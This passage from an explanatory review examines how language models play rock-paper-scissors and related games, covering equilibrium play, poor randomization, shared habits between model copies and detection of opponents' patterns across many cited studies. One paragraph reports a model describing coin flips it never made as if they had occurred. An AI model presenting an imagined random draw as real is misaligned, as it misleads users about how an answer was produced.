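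By the same reasoning, Mistral Large tied its copy in at least 16 rounds of every match that used the plain prompt. The spread of scores didn't rule out random play by these two models, but this many ties makes it very unlikely. They probably scored near zero because both copies had the same habits.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 reached its average differently. With the plain prompt, its results on the measure must have been three 1s and two 25s. Under uniform random play, a model would lose two rounds or fewer in only about one match in 200, but this happened in three of the five matches. Together with the large spread of scores, this suggests that each copy got well ahead in some of the matches.

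### Two descriptions of the same matches

The paper's main text says that most models were "approximating uniform randomization" against each other, since they used the three moves about equally often. The appendix says the large variance is a sign that the models "do not perfectly randomize", but that their deviations were not systematically exploitable.

The results support the appendix on the first point. Equal use of the three moves is weak evidence of randomness, because ROTATEBOT's fixed cycle also uses each move a third of the time. The spreads and the ties are better evidence, and they rule out uniform random play for several models.

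The appendix understates how exploitable Mistral Large is, since its plain version lost to the perspectives version by about 10 points a match. There are too few matches to judge how exploitable models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and the plain prompt are.

Studies of people show the same problem. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, re-examined an experiment by Barry O'Neill that had seemed to support equilibrium play in a zero-sum game. They found that successive choices were strongly correlated and that several players' moves depended on their opponents' earlier moves. *Nash at Wimbledon*, a study of professional tennis, tested separately whether serves in different directions win equally often and whether each choice of direction is independent of the last. Players changed direction too often for their serves to be random. A player can therefore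 match one prediction of equilibrium play and fail another, and an average score of zero is one of the easiest predictions to match.

### What copies do in one-shot games

If copies of a model share habits, they should also tend to make the same choice when they play a single round, with no history to react to. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models. Two were commercial, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other 11 were small models that anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Phi families.

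Each copy was told that its counterpart was the same model, but the copies could not communicate. Each received a payoff table with two to ten actions and returned a probability for each action. The experiment rotated the action labels so that a tendency to pick the first option listed would not look like coordination. Each two-player game had 12 to 30 trials. Including a set of team games, the experiment ran about 53,000 tests.

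A score of 0 meant that the copies did as well together as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium. The best possible joint result scored 1 and the worst scored −1. Rock-paper-scissors served only as an unscored control, because the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, whether or not they match.

Scores in the other games do show whether copies of a model choose the same action. In stag hunt and public goods games, where both players gain if both cooperate, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9. In anti-coordination games, where players gain by choosing different actions, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5.

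For example, a game might have two actions and pay each player 1 point if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Two players who choose at random differ half the time, which gives a score of 0. A score of −0.5 means they differ only a quarter of the time. Copies that score below −0.5 match in more than three rounds out of four, even though matching earns them nothing.

Sinishaw and colleagues explain this by saying that both copies have the same information and reason in the same way, so nothing leads them to choose differently. In rock-paper-scissors, the same tendency would produce ties. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large did tie often, but this supports the explanation only indirectly, because the two experiments have no models in common and the copies in the one-shot games were told which opponent they faced.

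The commercial models did not have this problem. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the anti-coordination games. Two copies following the same strategy could not score that high in the two-action example. If each copy independently picks the first action with probability *p*, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. The copies must have used some difference between their positions to choose different actions, possibly their assigned roles as Player 1 and Player 2.

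If a model played rock-paper-scissors differently as Player 1 than as Player 2, two copies playing each other would be using different strategies. Player 1's expected score could then be well above or below zero.

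## Whether language models can play an equilibrium

A near-zero score cannot show that a model is playing an equilibrium, so researchers have tested the abilities that equilibrium play requires:

- stating the equilibrium of a well-known game
- computing the equilibrium of an unfamiliar game
- producing moves that have the right probabilities and follow no pattern

A model can have one of these abilities and lack the others.

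### Stating an equilibrium and playing it

*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) tested Mistral v0.3, a small open model, on rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies. In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time.

The model gave the correct probabilities when asked for the equilibrium of each game. Silva then had it play each game 1,000 times, with and without an instruction to follow the equilibrium. The last column shows what an opponent who knew how often the model chose each move could earn, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

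| Game and prompt | Model's moves | Best reply earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, no instruction | Heads 77.9%, tails 22.1% | 0.56 |
| Matching pennies, "play the equilibrium" | Heads 81.6%, tails 18.4% | 0.63 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, no instruction | Rock 51.6%, paper 0%, scissors 48.4% | 0.48 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, "play the equilibrium" | Rock 6.7%, paper 18.7%, scissors 74.6% | 0.56 |

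Under equilibrium play, every row of that column would be zero. Telling the model to play the equilibrium made it slightly easier to exploit in both games.

When Silva asked for the choice as Python code, the model wrote a short program that picked each move with equal probability. Running that program gives equilibrium play in the original game. But the model still has to supply the right probabilities for the code to use, and it wrote the same kind of program after Silva changed the payoffs so that equal probabilities were no longer correct. In one altered game, paper against rock counted double, and the equilibrium was rock 1/4, paper 1/4 and scissors 1/2.

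### The equilibrium when paper against rock counts triple

The re-priced game of Georgousis and colleagues raises the same difficulty. When paper meets rock, the winner gains 3 points and the loser loses 3. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with chances *r*, *p* and *s*, the average payoff per round is

- *s* − 3*p* for playing rock,
- 3*r* − *s* for playing paper,
- *p* − *r* for playing scissors.

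The game is still symmetric and zero-sum, so its value is zero. In equilibrium all three payoffs must be zero, which requires *s* = 3*p*, *s* = 3*r* and *p* = *r*. Since the chances add up to 1, the equilibrium is rock 1/5, paper 1/5 and scissors 3/5.

Although paper can now win 3 points, its equilibrium probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5, and the extra probability goes to scissors, the one move that never wins or loses 3. In equilibrium, a player's mix of moves has to leave the opponent with nothing to gain by favoring any one move. If the player chooses rock too often, the opponent can gain by playing paper, so rock has to be rare enough, and scissors common enough, that paper has no advantage.

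A player who chooses each move a third of the time loses an average of 3 × 1/3 − 1/3 = 2/3 of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper, or 16 points over 24 rounds. Playing paper more often for its larger reward does not fix this, because a player who chooses paper 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each can still lose an average of 0.4 points per round.

More generally, each move's share is proportional to the points at stake between the other two moves. Those stakes are 1, 1 and 3 here, and 1, 1 and 2 in Silva's game.

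### Computing an equilibrium for an unfamiliar game

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested whether a language model can compute equilibria for games it could not have memorized. They filled payoff tables with random whole numbers from −9 to 9 and asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for both players' equilibrium probabilities.

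They scored each answer by its residual, which is the amount the row player could gain by switching to a best response plus the amount the column player could gain by doing the same. If *A* is the table of payoffs to the row player, and **p** and **q** are the two proposed strategies, this comes to

residual = max*ᵢ* (*A***q**)*ᵢ* − min*ⱼ* (**p**ᵀ*A*)*ⱼ*

The first term is the most that any row strategy can earn against **q**. The second is the least that **p** can earn against any column strategy. In equilibrium both equal the value of the game, so the residual is zero. Nie and colleagues divide the residual by twice the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs and count a result below 0.10 as a success.

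If both players use the equal mix in the re-priced game, each could gain 2/3 by switching, for a total of 4/3. Payoffs run from −3 to 3, so the scaled residual is (4/3) / 12 ≈ 0.11, which narrowly fails the test. In Silva's version the equal mix gives 0.08 and passes, so play can pass the test and still be noticeably off equilibrium.

The table shows success rates on 50 games of each size. Except where noted, the model had four attempts at each game and the best one counted.

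| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Equal probabilities for all actions | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Single action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| After training on solved games | 100% | 97% | 61% |
| After training on solved games, first attempt only | 100% | 84% | 33% |
| After training with the residual as the reward | 85% | 66% | 37% |

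The untrained model answered textbook games perfectly but did worse on random tables than a simple rule that never mixes. That rule does well partly because about two thirds of random 2×2 tables have an equilibrium in which neither player mixes.

Nie and colleagues trained the model only on 2×2 and 3×3 games, so the improvement on 5×5 games can't come from memorized answers. The trained model also solved 95% of 3×3 games embedded in 12×12 tables, where a rational player would rule out the added actions, but it solved only about 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. Training with the residual as the reward was less reliable, and three runs reached 58%, 40% and 14% on 5×5 games.

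These results come from one small model that had to answer in a strict format, with little room to write out its reasoning. Larger models that can reason at length do better, at least on 2×2 games.

### Finding the right mix and then picking one move

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. They played a lopsided version of matching pennies in which one prize was larger than the rest. With one set of prizes, in dollars and with the row player's first, the game looked like this:

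| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 400, 100 | 100, 200 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses top half the time and the column player chooses left a quarter of the time. If the $400 prize rises to $800, the row player should still choose top half the time, because the column player's prizes have not changed. The column player should now choose left only an eighth of the time.

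With the prize at its highest, all six models chose top, as one might expect from the larger prize, in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as the row player when they reasoned before answering. People chose top 96% of the time in an earlier experiment with this game.

The models sometimes worked out the equilibrium but still failed to play it. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies, and in all 28 from Gemma and Qwen, the model computed the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose top. Some models may have recognized the game. In one condition, 42% of Gemini's replies named the economists who had run the experiment with people.

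Picking one move is not necessarily a mistake. The prompt described a single round against a stranger, with no instruction to choose randomly. In equilibrium, every action in a player's mix has the same average payoff, so choosing only one of them does not lower the player's payoff unless the opponent can predict it.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) found a similar result when ten models played 27 games against the exact equilibrium strategy. One model did about as well as the equilibrium strategy itself, although none mixed their actions as it does. Being predictable lowered their scores little in these games, because an opponent who sticks to the equilibrium doesn't take advantage of it, and a model does worse only when it chooses bad actions.

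### Drawing a move from given probabilities

Foster also tested the models without a game. The prompt named two letters and gave the probability, from 1% to 99%, with which to choose each. Each decision started a new conversation. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the letter with the higher probability after reasoning, so they never picked a letter they were asked to pick with probability 1/3. Luna and Nemotron chose the letter with the higher probability in all but about 1% of their replies.

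Although language models normally sample each word from a probability distribution, a model that reasons first tends to settle on an answer before it writes the final letter. Reasoning doubled Qwen's average error in this task, from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

Some models describe a random draw that never took place. In an example from *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a model had to produce a 1 with probability 75% and otherwise a 0. It proposed flipping three coins and answering 0 only if all came up heads, then assumed that they landed tails, heads, tails. This method wrongly gives a 1 with probability 87.5%, and the imagined flips were no more random than any other text the model writes.

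*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports similar trouble with sampling in a test of eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the cause may be the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models played ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against an adversary that could see the probability of each of their moves. Models with assistant training did worse than those without it and became more predictable, especially after a win or a tie.

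A source of random numbers solves most of this. Foster offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. The table shows how far, in percentage points, their choices were from the target probabilities. Even perfect play would show an error of about 1 to 2.5 points because of chance.

| Model | Given probabilities, no tool | Given probabilities, tool | Game, no tool | Game, tool |
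|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 25.2 | 5.4 |

With the tool, all six models followed the given probabilities almost perfectly. In the game, the benefit depended on whether they used it. Gemma drew a number in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. Haiku drew a number almost every time.

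Foster then estimated how much an opponent could gain by studying half of a model's choices and playing against the other half. Even with the tool available, an opponent facing Gemini, Gemma, Qwen or Nemotron could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Models that can run code can use it to generate random numbers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of Gemini 2.5 Pro drawing a random digit with a four-line program. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a method that needs no code. The prompt tells the model to write a long, random-looking string and then derive its rock-paper-scissors move from it. The move can be only as unpredictable as the string, which the model still has to make up.

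### Patterns over many rounds

Repeated games create a different problem, because a model that can see its own earlier moves tends to switch too often. In another version of Foster's task, the models made ten decisions in a row and saw a list of their previous choices. Asked for a 50–50 mix, five of the six came close, choosing the named letter 49% to 55% of the time. But they switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, while a random player would switch half the time.

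All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Random choices would produce an even split in only about 12. Gemma appears to have treated the probability as a quota, so its frequencies were perfect, but an opponent could often have guessed its next choice.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* looked for such patterns in 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors between GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Rock against scissors counted double, so the equilibrium was to play rock 1/4 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4. The models chose the three moves about equally often, and an opponent who knew this could gain 1/3 of a point per round on average.

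This doesn't show that the models couldn't compute the equilibrium. The instructions stated only that a win paid more than a tie and a tie more than a loss, so the models had to work out the exact payoffs from the results of each round.

The stronger evidence is that a model's move often depended on the result of the previous round. A player can repeat its last move, upgrade to the move that beats it (rock to paper) or downgrade to the move that it beats (rock to scissors). In 63 of 126 records of a model's play in a match, this choice depended significantly on whether the model had just won, lost or tied. Chance alone would produce about six such records at the usual 5% threshold. More of the records may contain patterns, because this test would miss a fixed cycle like ROTATEBOT's.

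The most common pattern was to downgrade after a loss, which GPT-4o and o1 did more than 70% of the time. For example, a player who loses with rock to paper switches to scissors, which wins if the opponent plays paper again. But an opponent who expects this switch can win at least 70% of the rounds that follow its own wins.

Both Claude models also tended to downgrade after a win, which happens to be the right reply to an opponent who downgrades after a loss. If rock has just beaten scissors, such an opponent will probably play paper next, and the winner beats it by downgrading from rock to scissors.

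### The same habit against two bots

The models also played two bots that followed a rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss and chose at random after a tie. One bot repeated its move after a win and upgraded after a loss. The other downgraded after a win and repeated its move after a loss. The table shows wins minus losses over 50 rounds, averaged over three matches for each model.

| Player | Win-stay, lose-upgrade bot | Win-downgrade, lose-stay bot |
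|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.3 | −6.3 |
| o1 | 5.3 | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.0 | −20.3 |
| Average of the models | 4.5 | −6.4 |
| Average of human players | 2.0 | 6.4 |

A player who knew either bot's rule could expect about 30 more wins than losses. With only three matches each, most of the individual scores could be luck, but GPT-4o's 12.3 and DeepSeek-R1's −20.3 are too far from zero for luck to explain them.

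The habit of downgrading after a loss would explain why the models did well against the win-stay bot and badly against the win-downgrade bot. Suppose the bot's paper has just beaten the model's rock, and the model downgrades to scissors. The win-stay bot will probably play paper again and lose, while the win-downgrade bot will probably switch to rock and win again. If the model keeps downgrading, it will lose most rounds to the win-downgrade bot.

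The models barely changed this habit from one bot to the other. People adapted more, repeating a winning move over 20 percentage points more often against the win-downgrade bot. This was the right response because that bot usually repeats a losing move.

### What frequencies leave untested

Affonso (2026) reports a more favourable result in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a study of 25 models from seven developers. The models differed widely in how much they cooperated in other games, but Affonso writes that they approximated the mixed equilibrium in 20-round matching pennies. The paper does not give each model's move frequencies or test whether its moves followed a pattern.

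The design of the experiment could also produce a 50–50 split by itself. Affonso replaced heads and tails with neutral letters and shuffled the two options every round, a sensible way to keep a preference for one position from looking like a preference for one move. But with this shuffling, a model that always picked the first option listed would choose heads about half the time, in an unpredictable order, even though the model itself wasn't randomizing.

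Foster's results show that this can happen. When the prizes were balanced, Gemma chose whichever action came first in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player. Each action came first equally often, so Gemma chose top exactly 50% of the time overall.

The nine most advanced models in Affonso's study played only scripted opponents, with one match per opponent in each game. In a 20-round match, a player who flips a fair coin will get from 6 to 14 heads about 95% of the time, so choosing an action in 30% or 70% of rounds would not rule out equilibrium play.

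Equal move frequencies would be better evidence of equilibrium play if the model's moves also did not depend on its previous move, the opponent's previous move, the result of the last round or the order of the options.

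## Detecting a regularity in an opponent's moves

If a player's next move depends on its last move or on the result of the last round, an opponent can exploit the pattern, but only after noticing it. Some patterns are much harder to notice than others, partly because they involve more of the game's history.

### How much history a regularity uses

A regularity is anything in a player's behaviour that makes the next move easier to predict than a random draw. The next move usually depends on earlier ones, so we can grade regularities by how many earlier moves are involved.

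In the simplest case, the player favours some moves over others, regardless of what was played before. R226BOT, for example, plays scissors 60% of the time. An opponent only has to estimate three numbers, the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. If the next move depends on one earlier move, the opponent needs separate estimates of these probabilities after rock, after paper and after scissors, which makes nine numbers. Two earlier moves can combine in nine ways, which makes 27 numbers, and each further move triples the total.

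| Earlier moves that matter | Situations | Chances to estimate | Times each situation comes up in 10 rounds | In 24 rounds | In 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 10 | 24 | 300 |
| One | 3 | 9 | 3 | About 8 | About 100 |
| Two | 9 | 27 | About 1 | 2 or 3 | About 33 |

The last three columns assume that all situations are equally common. In a 24-round match, a player who keeps the largest table sees each situation only two or three times. If each has come up twice, an opponent choosing at random will have made the same move both times in a third of cases, so about three of the nine situations will seem to follow a rule when they don't.

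A player can learn faster by guessing what kind of rule the bot follows. For example, the rule "play the move that beats the opponent's last one" fills in all nine numbers of the middle row at once, and every round tests it. A random opponent has only a 1 in 81 chance of fitting this rule four times in a row. This helps explain how some models could beat the counter-last bot so often in only 24 rounds. But the player has to think of the right kind of rule and work out whose earlier moves matter, since ROTATEBOT's next move depends on its own last move and the counter-last bot's depends on its opponent's.

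### Early models over ten rounds

In some of the first tests of this ability, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play matches of only ten rounds against simple opponents (*Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*). A win scored 2 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0, so guessing would average 1 point a round.

Against an opponent who always made the same move, GPT-3 performed close to chance, GPT-3.5 did clearly better, and GPT-4 consistently chose the right move after about three rounds. When the opponent cycled through two or three moves, only GPT-4 clearly improved as the match went on. GPT-3.5 at one point described the opponent's cycle correctly and then concluded that there was no particular pattern. Against opponents who copied or countered the model's last move, GPT-4 had at most a slight advantage and the other two had none.

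All three models did about as well as guessing against an opponent who played one move 70% of the time and each of the others 15%. This opponent's moves were noisy but didn't depend on earlier moves, so the amount of history a pattern involves is not the only source of difficulty. The short matches don't fully explain the result either, because a player who assumed that the opponent would repeat its last move, and played the move that beats it, would average about 1.3 points a round from the second round on.

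### 300 rounds against 15 bots

Later models do much better in longer matches. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each model played 20 matches of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots, for a total of 90,000 rounds per model. The bots came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices, so the models could be compared with people.

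A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. These payoffs are not zero-sum, because the two players' scores add up to 2 whenever one of them wins. Choosing each move at random a third of the time is still an equilibrium, but two players could do better by taking turns winning, which would average each of them 1 point a round instead of 2/3. Copies of a strategy would also no longer have to average zero against each other. This matters little for the results, since the bots followed the same rules whatever the points, and the researchers compared win rates.

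Seven of the bots followed a set rule 90% of the time. A player who knew the rule could win about nine rounds in ten, while one who guessed would win a third. As before, moving from rock to paper, for example, is an upgrade, and moving from rock to scissors is a downgrade.

| Bots | Rule | Players who clearly beat chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Always upgrade, or always downgrade | People and all four models |
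| 3 and 4 | Counter, or copy, the opponent's last move | People and all four models |
| 5 and 6 | Repeat, upgrade or downgrade, depending on whether the bot just won, lost or tied | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 |
| 7 | As for 5 and 6, but also depending on how the bot changed its move the time before | None |

Bots 1 and 2 cycle through the moves, but about once in ten rounds they break this rule and continue from a different point in the cycle. A player who happened to cycle in sync with them but ignored their moves would soon be out of sync, so a lucky habit can't explain the high win rates against these bots.

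The players performed near chance against bot 7, probably because they never tried combining the last result with the bot's previous change of move. They had plenty of evidence to detect the rule. It distinguishes nine situations, each of which would come up about 33 times if they were equally common, and the bot follows it 90% of the time.

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people overall. Much of their advantage seems to come from learning faster, since they approached their highest win rates sooner but people eventually reached a similar level. GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell as the matches went on, although a player who counts accurately should do better against these seven bots as the record of moves grows. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that this model can't make good use of a long history.

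The comparison with people is somewhat uneven. Before every move, each model received the full record of the match and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw only the latest moves and result, and had to remember the rest. But people knew that the bot's strategy was fixed, which the models' instructions didn't mention.

The other eight bots adapted by counting patterns in the player's moves, such as how often the player upgraded after a loss, and choosing the move that would beat the one they predicted. Players generally won less often against these bots. The two hardest exploited people and GPT OSS 120B, whose win rates fell below the one third expected from random play. The other three models did only slightly better than random play against those two.

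### Programs fitted to the choices

The researchers also looked for short programs that could predict a player's moves, because win rates don't show how the player chose them. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises programs to improve a score. Each program received the moves and points from the last round, plus anything it had stored from earlier rounds, and returned a probability for each possible next move.

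Programs scored well if their code was simple and they gave high probabilities to the moves the player made, including in matches the researchers had not used to fit the programs. For people and for each model, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues then studied the simplest program that predicted moves almost as well as the best one.

All five programs combine two ways of learning. One is to record what each move has earned on average and prefer the moves that have earned more. The other is an opponent model, which counts the opponent's moves, forecasts the next one and favours the best reply. The opponent models differ in size:

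| Player | What the opponent model counts | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People | How often the opponent makes each move | 3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent makes each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | What the opponent plays after each of its own moves | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | What the opponent plays after each pair of its own moves | 27 |

The researchers conclude that the stronger language models won more because they kept more detailed models of their opponents. The sizes of these opponent models are consistent with the win rates, but other parts of the programs could also have contributed.

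None of these opponent models takes account of the player's own moves, so none can represent the counter-last rule directly. The record of earnings can, because in every program except the one for GPT OSS 120B it has a separate entry for each combination of moves in the previous round. Against the counter-last bot, a player who keeps such a record will learn that scissors does well after they have played rock, without having to forecast the bot's moves. This could be how people beat bots 3 and 4 even though their opponent model has only three numbers.

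The programs for the four models also learn from moves that the player did not choose, by calculating what those moves would have earned. The program for people does not, which is another possible reason why people learn more slowly. The difference between 9 and 27 numbers may not matter much, because the programs for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 predicted the choices of one another's models almost as well as those of their own.

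Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues classify people and all four models as level-1 players. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a level-1 player models its opponent but assumes that the opponent isn't modelling it in return. This would explain why even the stronger models gained so little from the hardest adaptive bots. Those bots predicted the player's moves, so a player could beat them consistently only by working out what they expected and doing something else.

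The researchers present the programs as hypotheses that predict the choices well, and do not claim that they describe what happens inside a person or a model. The programs leave much unexplained. The one for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's actual moves a typical probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The preference for simple programs could also hide deeper reasoning. If a model considered the bot's expectations only now and then, a program that left this out would be simpler and predict almost as well.

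### Naming the strategy

A player can learn which moves score well without identifying the opponent's strategy. Some researchers test recognition separately by showing a model a match between two other players and asking it to name their strategies.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, asked GPT-4o mini, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify both players' strategies from a list of 19. Sixteen were fixed, such as always playing paper or playing rock half the time, and three reacted to the opponent's last move. Each match lasted 200 rounds, and the models could see at most the latest 50. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which each model named both strategies correctly.

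| Model | Rock-biased player against always-paper | Two players with different biases | A player who ignores the opponent against a reactive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.5% | 41.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the errors are understandable because the list contains similar strategies. Two candidates play paper half the time, but one plays rock a sixth of the time and the other a quarter. In 50 rounds, the first will play rock about 8 times and the second about 12 or 13, but chance can easily shift either count by 3.

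The near-zero scores in the last column are harder to interpret, because the study describes the first player in that match as favouring the paper move in one place and as random in another. If the match used one version and the answer key used the other, a model that identified the player correctly would still have scored zero. If the first player was random, the match was also a hard test, because the reactive player would have made each move equally often and its move frequencies would have looked random too.

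*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with almost the same task. It tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (with and without thinking). Each model read a record of 100 to 1,000 rounds and chose from 16 fixed strategies and three reactive ones, which countered, copied or lost to the opponent's last move.

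On average, every model was better at naming the fixed strategies than the reactive ones, although for GPT-5 the difference could be due to chance. The more surprising result is that longer records did not help and often hurt. These were the success rates for two of the models:

| Model | Fixed, 100 rounds | Fixed, 1,000 rounds | Reactive, 100 rounds | Reactive, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
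| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 66% | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 30% | 58% | 40% |

The records contained enough information to identify the strategy, since a simple program that calculated how well each strategy on the list fitted the moves picked the right one every time, even with only 100 rounds. The models' difficulty seems to be keeping track of a long list of moves, which may also be why GPT OSS 120B did worse as its matches went on. Arranging the record as a table with one row per round did not reliably help. With 100 rounds, it raised GPT-5-mini's success rate to 98% on fixed strategies but lowered it to 29% on reactive ones.

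A model that can run code could count the moves with a short program and avoid the problem. These results date from April to July 2026, so the strongest models of December 2026 may do better even without code.

In another part of the experiment, the models had to name the two players' strategies and then continue the match as those players would. When they misidentified a strategy, their continuation often still had the right move frequencies. The frequencies matched almost exactly for 42% of 282 misidentified strategies. A forecast can therefore get the frequencies right and still be useless for predicting a reactive player's next move.

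### Reading a rule and inferring one

A model that fails to name a rule may be unable to infer it from the moves, or it may not understand how a player following the rule would move. Showing the model the rule removes the need to infer it.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested a model on 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model read each program's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. In one version of the test, they removed the comments and replaced the program's name so that the model couldn't rely on a familiar one such as tit-for-tat. In a harder version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

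The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the original code and 84% with all the names replaced. Mistral Small, a weaker model, was right 40% of the time when it answered directly and 80% when it reasoned step by step. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time.

The models made more mistakes with programs that choose some of their moves at random, but the answer key may explain part of this. A program that cooperates 90% of the time will cooperate ten times in a row in about 35% of matches. The answer marked correct then depends on chance in the match the researchers used to determine it.

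With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 answered correctly about 85% of the time in this test. It correctly identified only 42% of reactive strategies from 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, even though those strategies are much simpler than most of the 239 programs. The gap suggests that inferring a rule from a long record may be the harder part, but the tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of possible answers.

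Models sometimes misapply a simple rule even after identifying it correctly. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave four of their models the true history of a match and asked them to predict a reactive player's next move. When the model had named the rule correctly, GPT-5 predicted the right move in 89.5% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking in 97.2%, and GPT-5-mini in 70%. The rules involve no chance, so applying the right one without error would give a score of 100%.

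Rules that use more history are harder to apply as well as to find. The same researchers had models continue sequences of the letters A, B and C in which each letter's probabilities depended on the previous one, two, four or eight letters. The models generally made some use of the dependence when it covered up to four letters, but most did much worse with eight, which can form 6,561 different sequences. Giving them the full table of probabilities did not reliably solve the problem.

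In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), a model watched a hidden program play a game and, without reading its code, had to write a program that behaved the same way. The 75 hidden programs covered five games, including poker and a game of competing snakes, and some ran to more than 400 lines. The researchers measured how much a simple starter program's actions differed from the hidden program's, and how much of that difference the model's version removed.

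GPT-5 did best of the 12 models, closing 72% of the distance on average, and GPT OSS 120B did worst, closing 34%. GPT-5.5 with low reasoning effort matched the most programs almost perfectly, but only seven of the 75. So models can infer a good deal about a complicated rule from behaviour, but they usually miss part of it.

The models could also write their own opponents for the hidden program to see how it responded. This improved the result in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, though often only slightly. On a scale from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1, the distance fell from 0.26 to 0.20 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only from 0.16 to 0.15 for GPT-5.

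A rock-paper-scissors player can experiment in the same way, and sometimes has to. For example, a player who has only played rock against a reactive bot has no evidence of how it responds to paper or scissors.

### Another mind or a predictable sequence

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and intend "theory of mind" or "mentalization". Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues treat opponent modelling as a form of theory of mind. They suggest that theory of mind may have improved more generally, because the models they tested did much better than those tested by Fan and colleagues.

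Beating simple bots is weak evidence that a model represents its opponent's beliefs or intentions. The program that named every strategy correctly compared the moves with a list of rules, without representing beliefs or intentions. Bots that follow a cycle have no expectations about the player for a model to represent. In Wang and Liu's experiment, o3's explanations also read like statistics. It identified one player by noting that the player had never chosen rock and had split its moves about equally between paper and scissors.

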